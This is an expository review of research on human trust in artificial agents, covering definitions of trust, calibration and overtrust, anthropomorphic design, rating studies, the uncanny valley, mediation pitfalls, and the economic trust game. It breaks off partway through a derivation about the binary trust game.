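# Trust in artificial agents: how human-like cues, economic games and reliability are studied

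## What it means to trust an artificial agent

Research on trust in artificial agents covers how people come to depend on software, chatbots, virtual characters and robots. Psychologists, economists and engineers study this with different methods. Older work dealt with autopilots, factory controllers and military systems, which operators could rely on too much or too little. Newer work deals with conversational agents that often have human names and give advice on almost anything. In both areas, researchers ask whether human-like features raise trust, whether people act on the trust they profess, and whether trust follows how reliable an agent actually is. The answers depend a good deal on what a researcher means by "trust".

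Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The chatbot answers that he may not and suggests she take him to court, which costs a fee that she loses if the answer is wrong. The chatbot's *actual trustworthiness* depends on how accurately it answers questions about tenancy law and whether its maker designed it to inform her or merely to please her. Its *perceived trustworthiness* is her judgement of those matters, which she bases on a fluent paragraph and perhaps a friend's recommendation, and which may be wrong. If she ticks "agree" beside "I trust this system" on a researcher's questionnaire, that is *reported trust*. If she pays the fee and files the claim, that is *trusting behaviour*, an act that exposes her to loss if the chatbot is wrong. She is the trustor, the party taking the risk, and the chatbot is the trustee.

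In practice, trust and trustworthiness often differ. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, stresses that people infer trustworthiness, often quickly and from limited cues, so an engineer can make a system safer but cannot program the impression it leaves. For example, developers of explainable AI make a system's inner workings easier to follow partly in the hope that people will trust it more, but experiments have found mixed evidence that they do.

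People may rely on a system more or less than their stated trust suggests. Some say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes are high. Others follow a system they say they distrust. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Whether researchers find a penalty for machines can therefore depend on whether they measure reported trust or revised judgements.

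### Two definitions and what they share

Much of this literature uses a definition of trust from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor is willing because she expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and she remains willing whether or not she can monitor or control that party.

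Vulnerability distinguishes trust from related concepts such as cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee has little to lose, so his cooperation is not evidence of trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction and will not trust him with such news.

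The other important word is "willingness". A trustor who is willing to take a risk faces none until she acts. Mayer and colleagues propose that she acts when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, so the tenant could trust the chatbot as much as before and still stay at home if the court doubled its fee. They conclude that researchers can measure trust with a survey or something like it, but must observe what people do to measure risk-taking.

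In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends partly on the trustor, since some people are readier than others to trust anyone. This propensity matters most before she knows anything about the particular trustee. Trust also depends on three qualities she perceives in the trustee. *Ability* is skill within a specific domain, *benevolence* is the wish to do the trustor good apart from any profit in it, and *integrity* is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. They give the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A brilliant and scrupulously honest manager who feels no attachment to her might report her mistakes for the good of the company, so she may not admit them. A kind manager who does not know how the company works could damage her career while trying to help. When a trustor does take the risk of trusting someone, the result affects her view of all three qualities.

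Engineers needed a definition of trust that applied to machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves the individual vulnerable, where the agent may be a person or a piece of automation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, suggest that the change from the earlier definition's "willingness" to "attitude" comes from theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine, and *reliance*, meaning acting on what the machine advises or does, as the behaviour that may follow. Trust does not always lead to reliance, because an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find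 that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. By the same reasoning, someone may follow an agent's advice because checking it would take all afternoon, in which case their reliance is little evidence of trust.

Lee and See also adapt the three bases of trust to automation. Ability becomes *performance*, which covers what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes *process*, which covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes *purpose*, which covers why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. This last change attributes goodwill to the designers instead of the automation. That is natural enough for an autopilot, but when a chatbot says it is happy to help, users may attribute the goodwill to the chatbot itself.

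More recent work often divides trust into two kinds, according to its basis. *Performance trust* is trust that an agent is able and accurate, and *moral trust* is trust that it is honest and well-meaning. They correspond roughly to competence and warmth, the two main dimensions on which people judge one another.

| Basis of trust between people | Counterpart for automation | Kind of trust | What the tenant might ask |
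|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Performance trust | Does it get tenancy law right? |
| Integrity | Process | Moral trust | Would it admit that it did not know? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Moral trust | Did its makers build it to help me? |

The fit is not perfect, since an algorithm can suit its task without being honest, but the distinction matters when interpreting results. People strongly distrust autonomous weapons, even though these might well outperform soldiers, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Everett and colleagues also describe a comparison of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps and morality was the stronger one for killer drones. Yet a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale, so researchers cannot tell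 from a higher score which kind of trust has risen.

### Trust by whom, in what, and why

The review by Everett and colleagues organises the field around six principles. Three are that people infer trust, that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct, and that trust concerns morality as well as performance. The other three are that trust is specific to the agent, varies between individuals, and serves the trustor's goals.

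Mayer and colleagues argued that, when asking about trust between people, "Do you trust them?" needs the addition "to do what?". The same is true of trust in machines. In a global survey of 48,340 people, respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Reported trust also varies widely between countries. One systematic review put average trust in AI at 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia, though Everett and colleagues warn that such gaps may partly reflect how people in different places use rating scales.

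The principle about the trustor's own ends has been studied least, and it may be the hardest to reconcile with the idea that trust depends only on an agent's quality. People put more trust in a self-driving car that protects its passengers than in one that protects pedestrians. In a die-rolling task where lying paid, participants cheated more when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm, which they relied on to give them cover.

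### Calibrated trust and overtrust

People can trust automation too much, although designers and companies often treat more trust as better. Lee and See begin with two accidents that show the danger. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over while it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust is also a problem. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

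Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the agent can do. *Overtrust*, or trust that exceeds the agent's capability, leads people to use a system where they should not, while *distrust*, or trust that falls short of it, leads them to reject help they could have used.

Lee and See add two further properties, since it is not enough for trust to be near the diagonal on average. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes better agents from worse ones. Someone who trusts a chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution, whatever her average. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The tenant's trust would be specific if she let the chatbot draft her letter but looked up the statute herself.

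People who are disposed to trust do not necessarily trust too much. In an experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers noticed 18.7 per cent. Researchers had expected the opposite. Lee and See suggest, only as a question for further study, that trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can and cannot do.

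Calibration is easiest to understand for performance, because one can count an agent's errors. It is much less clear what trust in an agent's sincerity should match. A chatbot could be accurate about tenancy law and still steer its user towards a law firm that pays its maker. Everett and colleagues apply calibration to trustworthiness as a whole and conclude that the aim should be AI that deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. They cite studies that found overtrust in risky financial decisions, in telling enemy combatants from civilians, and in identifying food.

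### The objection that machines can only be relied on

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine. On their view, genuine trust is a relationship between persons. It requires a trustee who can be moved by goodwill or can recognise and honour a commitment, and a machine has no such motives. They hold that a person can rely on a chatbot as she relies on a chair, but cannot trust it, even if she thinks she does. Thomas Metzinger, whom Everett and colleagues quote, calls the idea of trusting a machine "conceptual nonsense".

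The usual reply is to concede the philosophical point about whether a machine can really take part in a relationship of trust, and to study whether people treat it as though it could, which experiments can address. The older definition, by Mayer and colleagues, leaves room for this. It excludes risks where there is no other party to be vulnerable to, so a farmer who plants crops takes a chance on the rain but does not trust the weather. But all it requires of a trustee is that the trustor *perceives* it as acting with volition. If the tenant perceives the chatbot that way, her attitude meets the definition even if she is wrong about the chatbot.

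In one study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This is weak evidence that people see machines as trustees rather than tools, since people also say that they trust a rope. Behaviour offers a better test. People may feel betrayed when a trustee fails, whereas a tool's failure is only a lost bet, and people who fear betrayal should act differently beforehand.

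The reply does not answer the whole objection. Talk of trustworthy machines may draw attention away from the companies that build them, which some critics call "agency laundering". There is a little evidence of a related shift among users, since participants in a simulated drone-strike task felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI had assisted them. So it seems reasonable to study trust in machines as a psychological fact while leaving open whether anyone should encourage it.

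### Why human-like features might matter

If people do treat some machines as trustees, the usual explanation is *anthropomorphism*. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) describes this as the tendency to give nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions. An *anthropomorphic cue* is a feature that suggests a human being, such as a face, a name, a voice or a chatty style. Designers control these cues, but they don't control *perceived anthropomorphism*, which is how human-like a person judges the agent to be.

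Human-like cues may matter because people apply social rules to computers automatically, an account researchers call "computers are social actors". In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, and that treating a machine as a mere tool takes an effort people rarely sustain. They say that anthropomorphism, in the sense of a mistaken belief that objects are human, is rare and is not the basis of these responses. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and mindlessness*, likewise describe politeness and reciprocity towards computers as overlearned habits.

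Its best-known evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness. A computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer on that same machine and gave it an average of 5.6, while ten others rated it on an identical machine in another room and gave it 4.5, much as people speak more kindly of a teacher to the teacher's face.

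Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. The effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, was −0.03. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Heyselaar concludes that people may have this habit only with technology that is still new to them. That could be right, but the experiment did not vary novelty, and the original study had so few participants that it could easily have exaggerated the effect or found one by chance. Heyselaar also notes that today's participants may assume all computers share data and so have been polite to both. The replication does weaken the claim that the response is universal and unaffected by experience.

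*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the account should also hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. This is an expectation that motivated a study, not a finding. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of considerate behaviour between people for use with robots, and its participants treated robots less considerately than they treat humans.

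Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo trace variation in anthropomorphism to three causes. First, people know human beings best, so they use that knowledge when something brings it to mind; Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples. Second, people want to explain and predict what happens around them, and attributing intentions to a puzzling object is one way to do so. Harris (2020) notes that this makes anthropomorphism more likely when a machine does not work as intended. Third, people want company, and those who lack it more readily attribute a mind to a machine.

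Neither account is a theory of trust, so their predictions about trust have to be inferred. If Reeves and Nass are right, cues should affect behaviour even among experts who insist that a computer is only a computer, and asking people about it will not reveal much. Users may even give polite answers when a chatbot itself asks how much they trust it. Applying social rules to computers does not always favour the machine, because those rules also affect whom people like. Lee and See cite work in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while submissive users preferred gentler wording.

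If Epley and his colleagues are right, the same face or voice should have a stronger effect on a lonely or confused user than on a contented one who understands the system. People who see a mind in the machine can also trust or distrust it morally, since an agent with intentions can have bad ones. A chatbot that keeps making strange mistakes might therefore seem both more human and less trustworthy. Because Epley's explanation depends on what people perceive, ratings of how human-like an agent seems should help predict how much people trust it. That need not be true if people respond only out of habit.

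## Rating studies of human-like design

The most direct way to find out whether human-like design raises trust is to show people an agent and ask them about it. A researcher gives a chatbot a face, or a robot a different voice, and participants fill in a questionnaire. This is quick and cheap, and many studies collect no other data. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies from January 2023 to June 2025. Of these, 24 measured trust only through participants' own reports, and two measured it only through behaviour.

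The researchers also differed in what they asked. Twelve of the 33 studies gave no definition of trust. Seven studies took their questions from the most popular source, and 15 other sources appeared in one study each. Two experiments on "trust" may therefore have measured different things, so readers need to check the questions before interpreting the results.

### What the questionnaires ask

Engineers often use the trust in automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) introduced in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They asked people which words they associated with trust and distrust, and turned the answers into 12 statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers commonly reverse the scores on the distrust statements, then average all 12.

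This scale combines reliability and integrity into one score. Suppose the tenancy chatbot's makers change it to admit when it is unsure of the law. A user might raise her rating for "The system has integrity" from 4 to 6 and lower her rating for "The system is reliable" from 6 to 4. Her average would stay the same even though her moral trust rose and her performance trust fell.

*A multidimensional conception and measure of human–robot trust* (Malle and Ullman, 2021) describes the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, in which respondents rate how well single words describe an agent. Words about performance are scored separately from words about morality. Respondents can also answer "does not fit", which matters for machines because someone who thinks a thermostat can be neither sincere nor insincere can't accurately rate its sincerity on a scale from "not at all" to "very".

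Robotics researchers frequently use the Godspeed scales, by Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009). Participants rate a robot between pairs of opposite words, usually on a five-point scale, and their answers yield scores for anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. None of these scores measures trust, since people can find a robot very likeable without being prepared to depend on it. The scales mainly help experimenters check whether a human-like cue has raised perceived anthropomorphism as intended. The perceived intelligence score also mixes different qualities, since its items include both "incompetent–competent" and "irresponsible–responsible".

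| Questionnaire | What it yields | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation scale | One overall trust score | "The system is dependable"; "The system is deceptive" (reversed) |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Separate scores for performance trust and moral trust | "reliable", "competent"; "ethical", "sincere" |
| Godspeed scales | Five scores, none of them for trust | "machinelike–humanlike"; "unfriendly–friendly" |

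Respondents may not judge two kinds of trust separately, even when a study scores them separately. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) gave people two sets of questions about a talking travel assistant. One set, from research on trust between people, covered competence, benevolence and integrity, and the other, from research on technology, covered functionality, helpfulness and reliability. The two scores did not differ significantly for any of the eight versions of the assistant. Participants may have trusted it equally in both ways, or a generally good impression may have influenced all their answers. Respondents also risk nothing by giving the highest rating, whichever questionnaire is used.

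### Evidence in favour of human-like design

The best-known positive result comes from *The mind in the machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), which assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to an ordinary car, a car that controlled its own steering and speed, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People with Iris reported the most trust. The experimenters also staged a crash caused by another driver and measured how startled participants were and how much their heart rates changed, and the results were consistent with the trust ratings. Participants with Iris also blamed their car less for the crash than those with the nameless self-driving car did.

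The physical reactions make this more convincing than a questionnaire alone, because people can't easily startle less to please an experimenter. But staying calm in a simulated crash falls short of fully trusting behaviour, since nobody in a simulator can be hurt. The experiment also introduced the name, gender and voice together, so it does not show which of them mattered.

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design raised trust by d = 0.73, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 1.24. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average person who met the more human-like robot showed more trust than 77 per cent of those who met the less human-like one. At the ends of the interval, that figure would be 59 or 89 per cent, so the studies support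 a positive average effect, but it could be fairly small or very large.

The average effect on people's behaviour towards robots was 0.32. Human-like design may change what people say about twice as much as what they do, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two averages come from partly different studies, with different robots and tasks.

The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain (high heterogeneity), so 0.73 is a poor forecast for any particular robot. Some designs may have helped a great deal, while others did nothing or did harm.

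Describing a robot in human-like terms had very little effect (0.05) when nothing else about it was human-like. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with written pitches for AI products. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two self-driving vehicles, and asked 954 people which product in each pair they would trust more or expect to give better output. One randomly chosen pitch in each pair used human-like wording. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like pitch.

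Inie and colleagues found a partial exception in the first of their two studies, which described some products as systems that "know" or "decide" things. When participants chose for themselves as users, they picked the products described this way in 363 of 642 choices, or about 57 per cent. The second study attached each kind of wording to different products, and Inie and colleagues conclude that the combination of product and wording mattered more than human-like language as such. These results give limited support to critics who worry that journalists and advertisers create misplaced trust by writing about machines that "think". However, participants read fewer than 80 words about each product, while the public hears such language for years.

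Meta-analyses that go beyond robots also report a positive relationship. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covered robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. According to a summary by Haresamudram and colleagues, it included 108 independent samples and about 11,000 people, and found that anthropomorphism had a positive effect on trust. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites another meta-analysis, of 65 articles, which linked trust in AI to both anthropomorphism and the system's performance. However, Blut and colleagues use "anthropomorphism" to mean how human-like people perceive a system to be, not the cues that designers control. A correlation between that perception and trust is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a face, for example, than an experiment would be.

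### The uncanny valley

Roesler and colleagues left out studies designed to test the *uncanny valley*, so their average may not hold for robots that look almost human. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost but not quite human. Such robots make people uneasy, and liking drops sharply into the "valley". It recovers only when people can hardly tell the robot from a person. Mori drew this curve from personal experience and conjecture, and he thought movement would make the valley deeper.

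*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, used Godspeed ratings to look for Mori's curve. Likeability ratings rose with human-likeness ratings until about three-quarters of the way along the scale, where they levelled off. Movement made robots seem more human-like but did not change the shape of the curve. The meta-analysis found no valley, but hardly any of the robots were human-like enough to test for one. The median rating for human-likeness was 2.61 out of 5, and almost no ratings were above 3.5. A third of the evaluations were of NAO, a small plastic robot that is clearly not human. The samples were also small, with a median of 21 people. These results leave Mori's main claim untested, though they support the gentle rise he expected at the start of the curve.

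Liking a robot is also different from trusting it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of both uncanniness and trust, or something close to trust, such as credibility or willingness to use an agent. Of these, 41 tested whether the two were connected. Seventeen reported a direct effect on trust, 24 reported an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, and 10 found no effect. Ten studies reported both kinds of effect and are counted twice.

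Alipour and colleagues single out one experiment as perhaps the best evidence for a direct effect. Participants saw photographs of robot faces and decided how much play money to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to robots whose faces fell in the uncanny valley. Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the viewer's age and the robot's role. In a survey of 255 people, younger and middle-aged adults found nearly human robot faces less trustworthy, but among adults aged 60 to 87, trust increased as the faces looked more human. In another study, 505 people rated pictures of five robots, and their trust dipped less when they imagined the robot as a tutor than as a hotel receptionist.

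How an agent behaves may matter more than how eerie it looks. When 441 people took part in a simulated consultation with a virtual doctor, they found the computer-animated versions eerier than the cartoon or the real doctor. Eeriness did not significantly affect whether participants intended to follow the doctor's advice, but a good bedside manner did. In another experiment, with 48 people, a robot with a deliberately unsettling face caused less discomfort after it introduced itself, and participants judged it more competent after playing a guessing game with it.

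Counting studies for and against the uncanny valley is an imperfect test. Alipour and colleagues accepted each research team's own claim about what it had found, although 19 of the 53 studies used a limited range of agents, often only two. A study with only two agents cannot show a dip in trust followed by a recovery. If people trust the more human-like of two robots less, the cause might be the valley or some other feature of that robot, such as an ugly mouth. Methodologists who have written criteria for these experiments ask for at least three levels of human-likeness, and some ask for five.

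In about four-fifths of the studies, participants only looked at pictures, videos or transcripts. Forty-six studies relied entirely on what participants said. Seven also recorded what participants did, but none of those seven measured trusting behaviour towards an agent during a real interaction with it. An eerie appearance can probably lower trust at first sight, at least for some people, but this literature includes almost no research on whether it still does so once they have seen the agent work.

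### Seeing every version or only one

Some of the disagreement between rating studies may come from whether each participant sees every version of an agent or only one. Two experiments from 2026 made opposite choices and got very different results.

In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed 80 students in Shenzhen 18 mock-up screens from a medical chatbot. The chatbot appeared as a photograph of a woman, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. Its replies acknowledged the user's worries in half of the screens and were neutral in the other half. The medical information stayed the same. After each screen, the students answered five questions about trust adapted from the trust in automation scale, such as whether the chatbot's recommendations were generally reliable.

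The students trusted the chatbot most with the photograph and least with the icon, and they trusted it more when its replies were sympathetic. Both effects were very large as measured by partial eta squared, which was 0.90 for appearance and 0.74 for sympathetic replies. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor, after excluding variation due to other factors and to stable differences between people.

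Part of the explanation is statistical. Some people rate everything higher than others do. When each student rates every version, her ratings are compared with one another, so these differences drop out of the calculation. Ouyang and colleagues also averaged three similar screens for each combination of appearance and reply, which removed more noise. Removing noise makes small effects easier to detect, which is a good reason to use this design, but it also means that the 0.90 should not be compared with Roesler and colleagues' d of 0.73.

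The other part is psychological. A student sees a photograph of a woman above some medical advice and rates how reliable the advice is, then rates similar advice shown below an abstract icon. After a few screens, she can work out that the researchers care about the picture. She may give the answer she thinks they expect, a problem psychologists call *demand characteristics*. Even if she doesn't want to please anyone, she may base her answer on the picture because little else differs between the screens. Ouyang and colleagues randomized the order of the screens for each student, which prevents one version from always benefiting from coming first but does not hide the purpose of the experiment.

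The eye-tracking confirms that the students noticed the manipulation. After adjustment for area size, they looked at the photograph about three times as long as at the icon. They also spent about 13 per cent less time on the conversation text when the photograph was there. However, looking at a face is not evidence of trusting it, and less attention to the medical text is hardly a benefit. Comparing only the first screen each student saw could check for demand effects, but with 80 students and six combinations, each group would have only about 13 people.

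People do sometimes see several versions side by side, such as when choosing between two apps. Inie and colleagues' experiment resembled that situation, but their participants never saw the same product with both kinds of wording, which made it harder for them to tell that the study was about wording.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 participants asked a simulated chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, either a human name ("David") or a code, and either a chatty or a machine-like style. Each participant saw only one of the eight combinations, chosen at random. Afterwards, participants rated how human-like the chatbot was, as well as their *cognitive trust* in its competence and their *affective trust* in its warmth and goodwill.

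The cues had a modest effect on perceived anthropomorphism. The fully human-like adviser scored higher than the fully machine-like one (d = 0.35). Style made the most difference (0.18), followed by the photograph (0.13), and the name made almost none. But Reani and colleagues found that neither kind of trust differed significantly among the eight versions, whether they analysed the cues individually or in combination.

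The experiment with the travel assistant had a similar outcome. Haresamudram and colleagues showed each of 800 participants one three-minute video of a woman planning a holiday with an assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, with one of four voices ranging from a real human voice to an old-fashioned synthetic one. The main analysis left out one voice, a human recording with robotic effects, because 32 participants complained about it. Body and voice each changed perceived anthropomorphism, but the speaker unexpectedly scored slightly higher than the robot. Neither significantly changed trust, although the effect of voice on trust in Otto as a piece of technology came close (p = 0.051, against a conventional threshold of 0.05).

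Participants may have trusted every version of Otto about equally because the holiday planning succeeded in every video. The typical trust rating was already 5 or 6 out of 7, which left little room for a better voice to raise it. This explanation does not work for the investment adviser, whose average trust ratings were only about 4.1 out of 7.

The number of versions people saw may not explain the whole contrast, because the studies also differed in other ways. The medical chatbot and the investment adviser covered different subjects, and their audiences lived in different countries. The students in Shenzhen looked at still images, whereas the investors had a conversation. A proper test would randomly assign people to rate either one version of the same agent or all of them. Until someone does this, results from people who saw only one version are the better guide to ordinary use, because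 someone who opens a banking app usually meets just one chatbot and has no version without a face to compare it with.

### Why a correlation between ratings is not enough

Reani and colleagues still conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust, based on correlations between participants' ratings. Perceived anthropomorphism correlated with cognitive trust at 0.39 and with affective trust at 0.59, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reason that the cues made the adviser seem more human-like, which in turn led people to trust it more. Researchers call this kind of indirect effect *mediation*.

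The experiment randomly assigned participants to "David" or a chatbot identified by a code, so a reliable difference between those groups must come from the cues. But it could not randomise how human-like each participant found the adviser. One person who met David might enjoy new technology, give generous marks on most questionnaires and like the investment that the chatbot suggested. Another might be a sceptic who disliked the investment. The first will probably rate David as both more human-like and more trustworthy. Enough people like these two would produce a correlation between the ratings even if neither judgement influenced the other.

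The influence could also run the other way, because someone who has decided to trust an adviser may start to see it as more of a person. Participants gave all these ratings in one sitting just after the conversation, so the ratings cannot show which judgment came first. Controlling for age, gender, education and income does not resolve this either, since it leaves out the enthusiasm, the generosity and the liking for that particular investment.

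Reani and colleagues' conclusion could still be right. An indirect effect can exist without an overall effect if the cues also reduce trust by another route. The researchers note that a chatty style can make an adviser seem friendlier but less professional, which may matter more in finance than elsewhere. The small talk might have gained some trust by making the adviser seem human and lost about as much by making it seem unserious. If so, the theory would hold, but a designer could not add the small talk without getting both effects.

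The effect may also have been too small to detect. The most human-like version raised perceived anthropomorphism by 0.35 standard deviations over the most machine-like one. If the whole correlation of 0.59 between perceived anthropomorphism and affective trust were causal, affective trust should have risen by about 0.21 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.59). The same calculation gives 0.14 for cognitive trust. With around 157 people for each version, a comparison of the two extremes would miss a true difference of 0.21 about half the time. The experiment therefore does not rule out a small effect of human-like cues on trust, though it would very probably have detected one near Roesler and colleagues' average of 0.73.

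Mao and colleagues handle the same problem by reporting the two kinds of evidence separately. They showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post. The assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief reason for its output. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more. No other main effect of the random assignment, including those on trust, remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

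The ratings, by contrast, were correlated with one another. Participants who thought the assistant more intelligent also found it more human-like, and rated its ability, integrity and benevolence more highly. After Mao and colleagues controlled for perceived intelligence, perceived anthropomorphism was still associated with benevolence, but not reliably with ability or integrity. They did not vary any human-like cues, so they did not test whether such cues increase trust. But the results show how an agent that seems intelligent could be rated highly for both human-likeness and ability without one causing the other. They also suggest that if seeming human does increase trust, it may increase moral trust more than performance trust.

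The problem affects claims about why a cue works more than claims about whether it works. In the driving simulator, people randomly assigned to the car with a name and a voice trusted it more. This is good evidence that the features together raised trust, but much weaker evidence that they did so by making people see a mind in the car, because a voice might also reassure a passenger by breaking the silence. To show that perceived anthropomorphism itself raises trust, researchers would have to increase it in several unrelated ways, such as a voice in one experiment and a face in another, and find that trust rose in proportion each time. This would be stronger evidence because side effects like seeming unprofessional are unlikely to follow every cue to the same degree.

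## How the trust game measures trust and trustworthiness

Economists prefer *incentivised* experiments, in which they pay people according to their decisions, because questionnaire answers have no financial consequences. Their standard experiment on trust is the *trust game*, which *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced to study how people invest in strangers. One player sends money to another, who may keep all of it, so sending money is a form of trusting behaviour.

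### The rules and the arithmetic

Berg and colleagues split participants between two rooms and gave each person ten $1 bills. Each trustor in the first room could send any number of her bills to an anonymous trustee in the second. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent. The trustee then decided how much of the tripled money to return, and kept the rest along with his own $10. Researchers measure trust by the amount the trustor sends, and trustworthiness by the amount the trustee returns, called the *back-transfer*.

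Each pair played only once, without a contract, and neither the other players nor the experimenters could tell who had made which decision. So trustees who returned money were not doing it to earn a reputation, honor a contract or avoid punishment.

Suppose the trustor sends *x* dollars and the trustee returns a share *r* of the 3*x* dollars he receives. She ends with 10 − *x* + 3*rx*, which is the same as 10 + *x*(3*r* − 1), so sending pays only if *r* exceeds one third. He ends with 10 + 3*x*(1 − *r*). If she sends $6, he receives $18, and the outcome depends on how much of it he returns:

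| Share returned | Back-transfer | Trustor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4 | $28 |
| One sixth | $3 | $7 | $25 |
| One third | $6 | $10 | $22 |
| One half | $9 | $13 | $19 |

The two players have $32 between them in every row, compared with $20 if she had sent nothing. The total depends on how much she sends, and his decision only changes how it is divided between them.

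If both players care only about their own money, the trustee will return nothing, because returning money only reduces what he keeps and there is no second round. The trustor can foresee this, so she sends nothing. Each player ends with $10, although they could have shared $40.

### What people do

Few people behave this way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook's summary of the 1995 experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 trustors sent something. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent everything. Trustees returned an average of $4.66, or about 30 per cent of what they received. Trustors needed one third back to break even, so they lost 50 cents on average.

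The trustees differed greatly in how much they returned. Twelve of the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1 returned a dollar or nothing, while about as many returned more than their partners had sent. On average, trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17, and those who sent all $10 got back $10.20.

Berg and colleagues then tested whether people would still send money if they knew that many earlier trustees had returned little or none. They gave 28 new pairs a report of the earlier results before the game. The new trustors sent $5.36 on average, about as much as before, and received $6.46 back.

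*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 repetitions of the experiment, involving more than 23,000 participants. The average share returned was 0.372, according to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026). A trustor who sent $10 and got back that share of the tripled amount would end with $11.16, a small gain for risking the whole $10. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006) cites an earlier survey of experiments that put the average profit from trusting at around zero.

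These figures depend a good deal on how the experiment is run. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 games, Johnson and Mislin found that differences in procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in trust and 30 per cent in trustworthiness. A researcher who wants to know whether people trust a robot less than a person therefore needs to run both versions under the same conditions, because comparing her robot's results with another laboratory's human average could easily mislead her.

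### A version with two choices

Many experiments simplify the game so that each player has only two options. The trustor can take a safe payoff *s* or trust the trustee. If she trusts him, he can honour her trust, which gives her a higher payoff *r*, or betray it, which gives her a lower payoff *b*. (Here *r* is an amount of money, not a share.)

Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that he will honour her trust. Trusting then earns her *pr* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average. This is more than *s* when *p*(*r* − *b*) is more than *s* − *b*, so trusting pays if

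*p* > (*s* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*).

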